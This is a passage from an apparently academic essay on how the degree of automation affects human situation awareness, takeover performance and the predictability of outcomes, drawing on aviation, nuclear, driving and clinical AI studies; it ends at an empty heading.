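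Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down without human help. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, no person could react in time, so the automatic response has to be reliable. If it can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The hard cases are systems such as an aircraft in flight, which the crew must keep stable while they work out what has happened. For these, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. But no simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, and the better the automation works, the less its operators learn on the job. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

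Mica Endsley, who defends the levels of automation, extended the argument from the amount of automation to its reliability. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its overseers have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when needed. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a news report on Endsley's paper, lists complacency (reduced checking of a system that has been reliable), excessive trust and boredom as causes, all of which get worse as the automation improves. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley also points to changes in the information that reaches the operator and to the difference between actively doing a task and passively following it.

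If the conundrum is real, it limits how much safety a designer can gain from better automation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system hands over control once every 100 hours and operators cope with 95% of the handovers. An accident then happens about once in 2,000 hours. The designer improves the system until it hands over only once in 1,000 hours, but the operators are now out of practice and cope with only 60%. Accidents fall to one in 2,500 hours, so making the automation ten times more reliable has made the operation only 1.25 times safer. If the operators coped with fewer than half of the handovers, the improvement would have made the operation less safe. Experiments are needed to measure how much people's responses really deteriorate.

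### The lumberjack effect

Researchers call the expected pattern the lumberjack effect. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues explain the name with a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall." The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, for example software that only diagnosed a fault and software that also recommended what to do about it.

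The team ranked manual control 0 and gave higher ranks to versions with more automation. In each of the 18 experiments, every pair of versions had a clear order, unlike the sepsis software that diagnoses and the version that lists treatments.

They then ranked the versions in each experiment by performance. If two versions differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank, and otherwise they shared a rank. They compared this ranking with the ranking by automation using Kendall's tau, which looks at the versions two at a time. Tau is the number of pairs in which the more automated version did better, minus the number in which it did worse, divided by √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in performance). It is 1 if the more automated version always did better and −1 if it always did worse. Suppose an experiment compares three versions, and only the most automated one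 performs better than the other two. The more automated version then does better in two pairs and ties in the third, so tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

The table shows the averages across experiments. The last three columns give the number of experiments in which the outcome rose, showed no clear trend, or fell as the degree of automation increased.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) | Rose | No relation | Fell |
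|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

"Return to manual control" meant that the automation broke down completely and participants had to do its work by hand. When the automation kept running but gave bad advice, the team instead treated following that advice, or missing a problem because the automation had missed it, as a sign of poor situation awareness.

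The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the evidence of harm is weaker. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which only look for an effect in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double them to about 0.06 for failure performance and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. However, the method may have missed real effects, because it treated every non-significant difference as a tie and many of the experiments were small.

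The harm seemed to grow unevenly with each step. Six of the experiments compared automation that helps people analyse a situation with automation that helps them choose what to do, which in the hospital is the step from diagnosing sepsis to recommending a drug. Across these six, tau averaged 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people no longer need to keep track of the situation once the software chooses the action. People who choose for themselves do need to, and they remember the situation better because they worked it out.

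*Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* describes another of the 18 experiments, and its results fit this explanation. When the automation was unreliable, participants took longer to detect a coming collision if it had been handling later stages of the task than if it had only been gathering information. They had also paid less attention to the aircraft's altitudes and destinations, which statistically accounted for the delay.

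The figure of −0.90 needs caution, though. Only two of the six experiments reported performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and two of the meta-analysts had worked on both. The average for the other seven experiments is −0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero. That is expected if the boundary is real, because those seven did not cross it. But the evidence that performance after a breakdown drops sharply at the boundary therefore comes from a single research group.

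### From average performance to spread

All these results show that average performance tends to be better with more automation while it works and worse after it breaks down, but they don't show whether outcomes become harder to predict. If breakdowns are rare enough, steadier routine performance could still make outcomes more predictable overall. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, connects average performance to predictability.

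Suppose every case ends with some loss, such as minutes of delay or days in hospital. The automation fails in a share q of cases. Let m be the average loss and s its standard deviation, with r for routine cases and f for failures. The variance of the loss over all cases is then

(1 − q)s_r² + q·s_f² + q(1 − q)(m_f − m_r)²

The first two terms measure how much losses vary among routine cases and among failures. The third grows with the square of the gap between the average loss in a routine case and the average loss in a failure. The total variance is the lowest expected squared error a forecast of the loss can have if the forecaster can't tell beforehand which cases will be failures.

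The lumberjack effect works on the third term. More automation lowers m_r and raises m_f, so the gap widens. Take two invented systems:

| System | Average routine loss (m_r) | Spread of routine losses (s_r) | Average failure loss (m_f) | Spread of failure losses (s_f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low automation | 20 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| High automation | 10 | 3 | 110 | 30 |

At a failure rate of 1%, the three terms for low automation are 99, 2.25 and 3.96, which add up to about 105. For high automation they are 8.91, 9 and 99, about 117 in total. Nearly all the uncertainty with low automation comes from ordinary variation between routine cases, and nearly all the uncertainty with high automation comes from the gap. The balance between the two systems depends heavily on the failure rate:

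| Failure rate | Variance, low automation | Variance, high automation | Average loss, low automation | Average loss, high automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 101 | 20 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| 1% | 105 | 117 | 20.2 | 11.0 |
| 5% | 125 | 529 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

The variance of the loss is the same at both levels of automation when the failure rate is about 0.9%. More automation makes the loss easier to predict below that rate and harder to predict above it. The average losses don't become equal until the failure rate reaches 12.5%. Between these two rates, the highly automated system has a lower average loss but a less predictable one, so a designer who looks only at averages would miss the drop in predictability.

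The comparison assumes that both systems fail equally often, but they may not. The variance of the low-automation system's losses barely changes with how often that system fails, so the highly automated system gives more predictable losses as long as it fails in fewer than about one case in 120.

Variance is also a poor guide to the risk of disaster. If losses follow a normal distribution within each kind of case, then at a failure rate of 0.1% the chance of a loss above 80 is about one in 260,000 with low automation and one in 1,200 with high automation, even though the variance is five times smaller with high automation. Someone forecasting an ordinary case should prefer the highly automated system, but a regulator worried about the worst cases may not.

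If a drug chart or another sign identifies the failures in advance, the third term disappears. At a failure rate of 1%, this reduces the variance from 117 to 18 with high automation, but only from 105 to 101 with low automation. A forecaster may also be able to predict how well a person will cope with a failure. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022) reports that people did worse after a breakdown if their trust in the automation had risen above their own usual level, but only among people whose trust was average or high to begin with.

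Without such signs, experience can mislead. Someone who has seen the highly automated system handle 100 cases without a failure would estimate the variance at about 9. If the true failure rate is 1%, the variance is 13 times as large, and there is still a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 cases. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 cases without a failure. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients with the software therefore can't tell which side of the crossing point it is on, though its designer may be able to.

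The 18 experiments can't show where the crossing point lies for a real system, because ranks don't measure the size of the gap and the meta-analysis did not examine the spread of losses. The experiments also can't test whether failures become rarer with more automation, because experimenters set the failure rate in the laboratory. Evidence for that claim has to come from records of systems in use.

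### The dispute over the nuclear control room

Another limitation of the evidence is that 14 of the 18 experiments used students and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that researchers should stop relying on constrained, artificial tasks and study the problems that designers of real systems face.

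Eight crews of three tested the plant's pressure-relief system, both by hand and with a computerised procedure system that guided them through the steps at three degrees of automation. About half an hour in, a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block it. The stuck valve mattered again after a disturbance elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. They did not find the expected changes in workload or in how well the crews handled the failure.

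Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections, mainly that the valve had failed, not the procedure system. A fault-management tool that keeps working may well improve how people manage faults. In a commentary, Endsley agreed with the other four objections but not with this one, because she thought the fault was typical of what goes wrong in practice. The procedure system also couldn't continue after the valve stuck, because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step. The crews lost some of its help, but it never misled them. The experiment is therefore much more informative about automation that visibly stops than about automation that continues with a wrong answer.

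Another objection concerned how situation awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators rated how important different readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario people may have worked out what they had not understood during it. In a 2024 rejoinder, the two researchers answered that nobody has a properly validated measure for this kind of plant, and that the meta-analysis had also accepted indirect measures. Their complaint about a double standard is fair, but it doesn't make their result more reliable. The reported rise in awareness deserves little weight, and some of the losses of awareness in the meta-analysis deserve less weight than they were given.

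Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to show a difference in failure performance. The two researchers had a stronger reply to this objection, because they had added data from two more scenarios in the same series. By their calculation, this gave the test a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. Response times and task performance still did not differ significantly between the degrees of automation (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). They could have missed a small effect, but probably not a collapse like the one in the two Berlin experiments.

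The remaining objections were that the two researchers didn't measure routine performance and discounted the operators' own opinions. Without a measure of routine performance, the experiment could test only the failure half of the trade-off, although that is the half in dispute. The operators had reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect would suggest. The researchers thought this might reflect the novelty of the system, and the ratings are consistent with either explanation.

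Endsley also reviewed a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and classified 58% as involving a loss of situation awareness. These cases show that experienced crews can lose track of an automated aircraft, sometimes with fatal results. But the list contains no uneventful flights and no comparison with less automated aircraft, so it can't show whether the problem grows with the degree of automation, or how it compares with the accidents that automation has prevented.

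Part of the disagreement is about what the lumberjack effect means. The two researchers read it as a general prediction that more automation will make failure performance worse, so a few well-designed experiments that failed to find the effect would be strong evidence against that prediction. Endsley reads it as a statement about probabilities, which also depend on training, how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing, and whether other tasks compete for attention. Her reading is easier to defend, but if the effect depends on all these conditions, the degree of automation alone is not enough to forecast how a particular crew will cope. Wickens and colleagues conceded that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they called its application to such settings an open issue.

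### Tests with other kinds of failure

Researchers on different sides of the dispute agreed that laboratory failures are unrealistic. In most experiments the automation fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. In cockpits and control rooms, reliability usually varies with circumstances, and skilled operators learn which ones are risky. The experiments may therefore overstate how badly failures surprise professionals. They may also miss failures that are harder to handle than a sudden stop, such as a controller hiding a leak.

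How often failures happen may matter more than the level of automation. In one experiment, pilots had to diagnose failures at different levels of automation, with failures in either 25% or 75% of trials. The level made no significant difference, but pilots who met failures more often diagnosed them better. This supports the part of Endsley's conundrum about reliability, though failures in real systems are far rarer than in either condition.

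*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a driving-simulator study at Macquarie University in Australia. People using automated driving recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, yet overestimated both their situation awareness and their readiness to respond. If this holds on real roads, drivers are poor at predicting how well they will respond when automation fails, and an overseer should not rely on their assurances. The study compared automated with manual driving, so it supports the general worry about automation more than the claim that each further increase in automation makes matters worse.

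An air traffic control experiment published in 2025 tested that claim more directly, and the result counted against it. The 192 participants had one of two kinds of automation, or both together. The less automated kind highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or close to it and left the participants to keep them apart. The more automated kind resolved the conflicts itself. In each case the automation failed once. Among participants who had only one kind, those with the highlighting were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the failure than those with the automatic resolution. The participants with only the highlighting had apparently come to search for conflicts only among the aircraft it marked.

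When participants had both tools, the less automated one, highlighting, was a good safeguard only if it kept working when the automatic resolution failed. In that case, the highlighting still showed the conflict, and participants noticed the failure about 24 seconds sooner than those who had the automatic resolution alone. If both tools failed, participants missed the failure more often than that group did, by 15 percentage points.

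## The case that shared decisions are the least predictable

In that experiment, people who divided the job with the software missed more failures than people who left the conflicts to it. The result fits another account of automation, in which outcomes are fairly predictable at either end of the scale and least predictable somewhere between. When a person or a machine works alone, the outcome depends on the errors of that one party. When they share a decision, it depends on the errors of both and on whether the person notices the machine's.

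A small calculation shows how much noticing can matter. Suppose the sepsis software gives a wrong recommendation for 10% of patients, and a doctor has to approve each one. A careful doctor rejects 90% of the wrong recommendations and 1% of the right ones. A hurried doctor rejects only 20% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right treatment, and rejecting a right one to the wrong treatment, the joint error rates are:

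- careful doctor: 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 1.9%
- hurried doctor: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17%

If the software acted alone, the error rate would be 10% on every ward, so a hospital board that doesn't know its doctors could predict a ward's error rate much better than it could with doctors involved. This advantage disappears when the board predicts an error for a single patient. If the two kinds of doctor are equally common, the average error rate with doctors involved is about 9.5%, and the best possible Brier score is 0.086, slightly better than the 0.090 for the software alone.

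Adding a second source of error doesn't necessarily make the result more erratic either, because independent errors partly cancel out, as they did with the bank's valuers. The view that shared decisions are the least predictable depends on evidence that people's ability to notice problems varies a lot or fails when it matters. Researchers have measured this most often in cars.

### How long drivers take to resume control

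The car industry has its own scale of automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car gives a warning. In this handover, the driver has to notice the warning, understand the traffic, choose a response, and get hands and feet back to the controls. The driver has to do all this within the time budget, which is the time left before the car reaches a situation the automation can't handle, such as a stationary car in the lane.

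*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. Each average covers a group of drivers, so individual times vary more than these figures show. In the slowest group, which had a 60-second countdown, individual times had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Across the studies, a group's average and its standard deviation correlated at 0.82, so the conditions that slow drivers down also tend to make them harder to predict.

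Some of this spread is harmless. Drivers who have plenty of time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, and takeover times averaged 3.95 seconds when urgency was low and 2.25 seconds when it was high. The drivers who never reacted are a bigger worry. They had no takeover time, so the averages omit them, although they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extremes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data can't show how likely these are.

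Knowing more about the driver helps a forecaster predict takeover time. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster. The team's statistical model also predicts slower takeovers at higher levels of automation, with an average of 1.62 seconds at level 2 and 2.15 seconds at level 3 or above in an urgent situation with an audible warning.

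In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and concluded that drivers differ too much for any fixed time budget to suit them all. Takeover times are usually right-skewed, meaning that a minority of drivers need far longer than the average. In one experiment from the review, young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed shape, about one driver in 60 would need more than 7 seconds, which is among the most common budgets in experiments, and about one in 1,500 would need more than 10 seconds.

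If the time budget is very long, drivers may take the early warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, which would help only as far as the car can make that prediction. They also caution against relying on simulators. They calculate that 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers from real cars took about 1.1 seconds on average, less than half the average in the simulator-based literature.

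Danger can increase after a takeover even when the driver responds quickly. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of 364 people driving on ordinary roads. They selected 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured the danger by the time to collision if neither vehicle changed speed, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these 2,031 cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. The drivers had often started to respond by then, but braking takes time to work. The same might happen to people who had been driving by hand all along, but the study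 didn't make that comparison.

Other results in the study count against the view. Wang and Zhou fitted one simple braking formula to 822 takeovers and tested it on drivers whose data they had left out. It typically predicted the gap to the vehicle ahead over the next five seconds to within 1.34 metres when it used the other vehicle's actual movements. When it had to predict those as well, the error rose to 1.84 metres. So these drivers' braking was fairly predictable once they had taken over, and a good part of the remaining uncertainty came from the other vehicle. The moment of takeover was harder to forecast. Given one moment just before a takeover and one that no takeover followed, the best version of their main model correctly identified the moment before the takeover 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

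### What drivers do while the car steers

How well a handover goes also depends on what the driver was doing before it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 articles that compared level 2 with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation, but their mental workload was about the same.

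The studies behind these averages disagree a good deal. For where drivers looked, Cochran's Q, a standard measure of disagreement between studies, was 114, when chance alone would give about 36. The workload results depended on how workload was measured. Drivers' own ratings suggested that manual driving was harder, although the difference could be due to chance, while tests of how quickly drivers reacted to a signal suggested it was easier. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies with no clear effect on workload had gone unpublished.

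In simulators, automation increased side tasks such as texting by about three quarters of a standard deviation, but that estimate comes from only three samples. On real roads, the increase was about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from zero. Road results also varied. Dunn and colleagues recorded two groups of drivers for at least a year. The 30 drivers in one group were more likely to do visual or manual side tasks when the automation was on, while the 120 in the other were not.

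A designer who knows only that a car has level 2 automation therefore can't say how attentive its driver will be at the next handover. Changes in drivers' habits over months of use add to the uncertainty. But these studies compare average behaviour with and without automation. They don't establish that drivers differ more from one another when they use it, which the view depends on.

### Advice and the better of the two

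A doctor who reads a recommendation usually has time to think about it, unlike a driver who has seconds to respond. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 370 measurements of the effect on performance from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. On average, then, an organisation would have got better results by finding out which was better and using only that one.

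To predict how its own doctors will perform with its software, a hospital needs to know how much results vary between experiments, as well as the average of 0.64. This spread can be roughly estimated. Dividing 0.64 by the reported t-statistic of 11.87 gives a standard error of 0.054. If the average rests on about 99 equally weighted experiments, as the 98 degrees of freedom suggest, the standard deviation between them is about 0.054 × √99, or 0.54. If the results are normally distributed, people would do worse with AI help than without it in roughly one experiment in eight. Some of this spread comes from small samples, so the true effects vary less.

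*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, self-updating meta-analysis from the same research group, shows that the pattern has continued into the period of generative AI. Across 1,955 measurements, people with AI help still did better than people alone, by an average g of 0.53. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35, compared with 0.23 in the earlier work, though the margins of error overlap. I², the share of variation between results beyond what sampling chance would produce, was 92.9% for the first comparison and 93.8% for the second. Nearly all the variation therefore reflects real differences between tasks, systems or people, although I² doesn't measure how large those differences are.

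Both meta-analyses suggest that it is hard to predict how much a new combination will gain or lose, but they don't show that combinations are less predictable than people or AI alone. If the AI was excellent in one experiment and poor in another, the combination's advantage over people would vary between the experiments, but so would the advantage of the AI alone. Researchers would have to measure the spread of results for people, AI and the combination on the same cases to test whether unpredictability peaks at intermediate levels of automation. The combination's shortfall against the better of people or AI alone is probably a little exaggerated, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the scores, and its score may partly reflect luck.

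### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

An experiment with nurses comes closer to such a test because it varied how good the AI's predictions were. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past cases from intensive care and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes that highlighted relevant readings, or with both the prediction and the notes.

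The researchers scored participants by how well their ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Compared with working without AI, scores were 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. If the average rating without AI is 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, the gap is 3. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 4.8. A loss of 100% closes it, and a loss of 110% reverses it, so participants are slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

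Averages would hide most of this. If, for simplicity, every prediction is either good, with a gain of 60%, or misleading, with a loss of 110%, the AI improves the average score as long as fewer than about 35% of predictions are misleading. If 10% are misleading, the average gain is 43%, which looks like a clear success even though the participants can't tell an emergency from a routine case in one case out of ten.

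The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy, so participants could have limited the damage. But they did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and misleading ones led them to misjudge even those easy cases. Showing the notes alongside the prediction made no significant difference. The notes alone had a similar but weaker effect in both directions, which suggests that less automated help produced a smaller spread. The researchers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes, so a hospital can't easily pick staff who will.

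The experiment supports half of the view that shared decisions are the least predictable. The spread was wider when nurses worked with AI than when they worked alone, but the algorithm alone would also have got the misleading cases wrong. The nurses largely passed on its errors, and the results don't show that they added unpredictability of their own. Nearly all the participants were students, and they judged records with no patient to examine or colleague to ask.

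### Counting the same evidence twice

Morey, Rayo and Woods think that AI assistance changed how participants assessed the patients, and don't blame a lack of effort. A mathematical model suggests one way in which a conscientious person can misuse good advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, consider a person who has some information about a case and then receives a recommendation from an AI. They split the effect of the recommendation into two parts:

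benefit of AI advice = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is the improvement an ideal reasoner could achieve by adding the AI's information to what the person already knows. The penalty is how far the person falls short of that ideal. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

The model mainly covers one source of the penalty, correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. For example, a doctor may see a worrying blood test and a sepsis warning from software. If the warning is based on the same blood test, a doctor who treats it as new evidence counts the test twice. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some conditions because the radiologists combined the information imperfectly.

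A simplified version with numbers shows how this works. Suppose a doctor estimates the best dose of a drug from h independent clues, each with an error variance of 100. The software uses a clues, of which s are also among the doctor's. Each party averages its own clues, so the expected squared error is 100 ÷ h for the doctor alone and 100 ÷ a for the software alone. A doctor who ignores the overlap gives every clue equal weight but enters the shared ones twice. Doubling a clue's weight multiplies its contribution to the variance by four, so the expected squared error becomes

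100 × [(h + a − 2s) + 4s] ÷ (h + a)² = 100 × (h + a + 2s) ÷ (h + a)²

In the table the doctor has 12 clues, and three quarters of the software's clues overlap with them.

| Clues the software uses | Shared with the doctor | Doctor alone | Software alone | Doctor who double-counts | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 9 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 12 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

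When the software is weak, the doctor does slightly better without it. When it is as good as the doctor, the pair does best despite the double counting. Above about 14.6 clues, the software alone does better than the pair. The full model gives the same sequence when the overlap is moderate. When the overlap is low, even weak AI helps. When it is high, the best choice goes directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But a doctor who learned which clues the software uses could correct for the overlap.

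This result is about accuracy, and it supports the view less than it first seems to. A weighted average of two estimates never has a larger expected squared error than the worse of the two, whatever the weights, so double counting alone can't make the shared estimate the worst of the three. In a yes-or-no decision, however, a person who accepts the software's wrong answers and rejects its right ones can do worse than the person or the software would alone.

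Double counting does make it harder for the doctor to predict how accurate the pair's estimates will be. The doctor in the bottom row thinks the estimate rests on 28 independent clues and so expects a squared error of 100 ÷ 28, or about 3.6, when the true figure is 6.6. The estimates are fairly accurate, but the doctor overestimates their accuracy and may not ask for another test when one is needed.

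### When a middle level keeps people involved

Some experiments suggest instead that intermediate levels of automation help people maintain situation awareness. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which later failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept, and they lost less at intermediate levels than under full automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the loss to people's passive role.

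Driving research supports this explanation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) compared manual driving with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver, while highly automated driving does both. Drivers completed 12% more tasks on an in-car screen with cruise control than when driving manually, and 161% more when the car also steered. A person who steers has to look at the road at least every three seconds or so, which leaves little time for anything else.

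The level of automation determined how much attention drivers could divert from driving, but the effect on situation awareness depended on how they used that attention. With either kind of automation, drivers who were told or motivated to look for objects around them noticed more than manual drivers did, while those who took up other tasks noticed less.

"Intermediate" therefore covers two different arrangements. With cruise control, the driver still has to steer, which requires watching the road. At level 2, the driver's whole job is to watch the road, and the car drives much the same for a while if nobody does. A middle level is likely to keep outcomes predictable when people have to act regularly to do their share, as in steering or choosing a route, and when they have time to use what they know after a failure. Outcomes are most likely to be erratic when people only supervise and then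 have seconds to respond. The lumberjack effect also predicts the worst failures in this second arrangement, which a driverless service avoids by never handing over to a passenger.

For advice on single cases, the time a person has to review the advice matters less than whether they have information that could reveal the machine's errors. A doctor who has examined the patient can notice that a recommendation doesn't fit. One who sees only the chart the software has already read is much less likely to notice, even with a long review. In the Bayesian model, even weak AI is useful when its information overlaps little with the person's.

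## The case that mutual anticipation matters more than the level

A doctor can get good results from the sepsis software without being more accurate than it, provided the doctor knows where it goes wrong. Suppose the software is wrong for exactly the 10% of patients who take a certain heart drug, and a doctor deciding alone is wrong for 20% of patients. A doctor who knows about the drug decides alone for those patients and accepts the software's advice for the rest, so 2% of patients get the wrong treatment (0.10 × 0.20). A colleague who doesn't know about the drug and accepts all the advice gets 10% wrong. If the colleague decides alone for a random 10% of patients as a precaution, the figure rises to 11% (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20).

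Both doctors use the same software at the same level of automation. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that a joint outcome is predictable when the person and the machine can each anticipate what the other will do. They argue that this can succeed or fail at almost any level of automation, so designers who ask how much to automate are focusing on the wrong variable.

### What partners need from each other

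The best-known statement of the view is *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004). Woods was also one of the researchers on the experiment with nurses. Klein and colleagues say that people need four things to work together. They must agree to do so, usually without saying so, and they must be able to predict one another and direct one another. They also need common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them understand each other's messages.

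Nobody can plan their own part of a joint task without some forecast of what the others will do. Teams that have worked together for years base these forecasts on shared knowledge and private habits, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on written procedures. People also warn each other when the usual forecasts stop working. For example, a driver rushing somebody to hospital turns on the emergency lights to warn other drivers that the car may not follow the rules of the road.

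Machines often give no such warning. The most automated flight systems of the day left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. An autopilot can mask uneven ice on the wings until the crew has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control, much as the plant's controller masked the leaking pipe. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues think such alarms nearly always come too early or too late. A good human colleague would mention the growing trouble before it became an emergency.

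Klein and colleagues warn that a machine that adapts to its operator may be harder to predict, and that the more it adapts, the less willing the operator may be to adapt to it. Adaptation can also fail when both partners adapt at once. Suppose a car has drifted 40 cm to the left, and the driver and the lane-keeping software each correct the whole error. The car ends up 40 cm to the right. The problem is solved if only one of them learns to leave the correction to the other. But if both learn this at once, neither corrects the next drift, because each has adapted to what the other used to do.

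Their remedy is to let people limit what the machine may do, using rules they can change without rewriting the software. The machine's behaviour becomes more predictable within those limits. They accept that the time and effort this coordination takes can outweigh its benefits. They also thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could take a full part in people's unspoken agreements. They wrote long before today's language models, which can at least generate a description of what they are about to do. That description only helps prediction if the system's behaviour then matches it.

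*Ten Challenges* argues from examples and contains no experiment. It also does not rank anticipation against the level of automation, so it shows at most that anticipation is necessary for good joint work.

### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into a method for engineers. Johnson had earlier denied that the ten levels are in a true order. The method asks a designer to provide three properties:

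- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's condition, and what the other knows about the task and its surroundings.
- Predictability: each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to rely on when planning.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply in both directions. A robot has to be predictable to its operator, and it also has to account for the operator's likely actions when it plans its own.

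To find out where these properties are needed, the designer breaks the job into small steps and lists what each one requires. For every possible performer, the designer then marks how well they could do the step alone and how much each other team member could help. For example, a robot may recognise a coffee mug most of the time, but a person who can see through its camera could make it more reliable, which gives the designer a reason to connect the two. Johnson and colleagues call this dependency "soft" because the robot could manage without help. They call a dependency "hard" when the robot couldn't, for instance when an object is too heavy for it to lift. They think that soft dependencies often separate great teams from good ones, and that ordinary methods overlook them because those methods stop once every step has somebody to do it.

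Help also creates new needs. A blind person who depends on a guide dog to get around needs a way to tell it where to go. Likewise, a hospital that buys software to spot sepsis needs to know when to trust it.

The method distinguishes systems with the same level of automation. For example, two versions of the sepsis software might each suggest one antibiotic and wait for the doctor's approval. One displays only the drug's name. The other also lists the readings it relied on, marks patients who are unlike those in its test data, and produces a new suggestion if the doctor corrects a reading. Both would get the same number on the ten-level scale, but only the second helps a doctor foresee its mistakes. But Johnson and colleagues tell designers to aim for only enough of each property to support the connections they have chosen, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

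They illustrate the method with their entry in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, where 26 teams from eight countries competed in three tasks. The teams also differed in talent and software, so the results can't show how much the design method contributed.

### Do levels predict anything in complex work?

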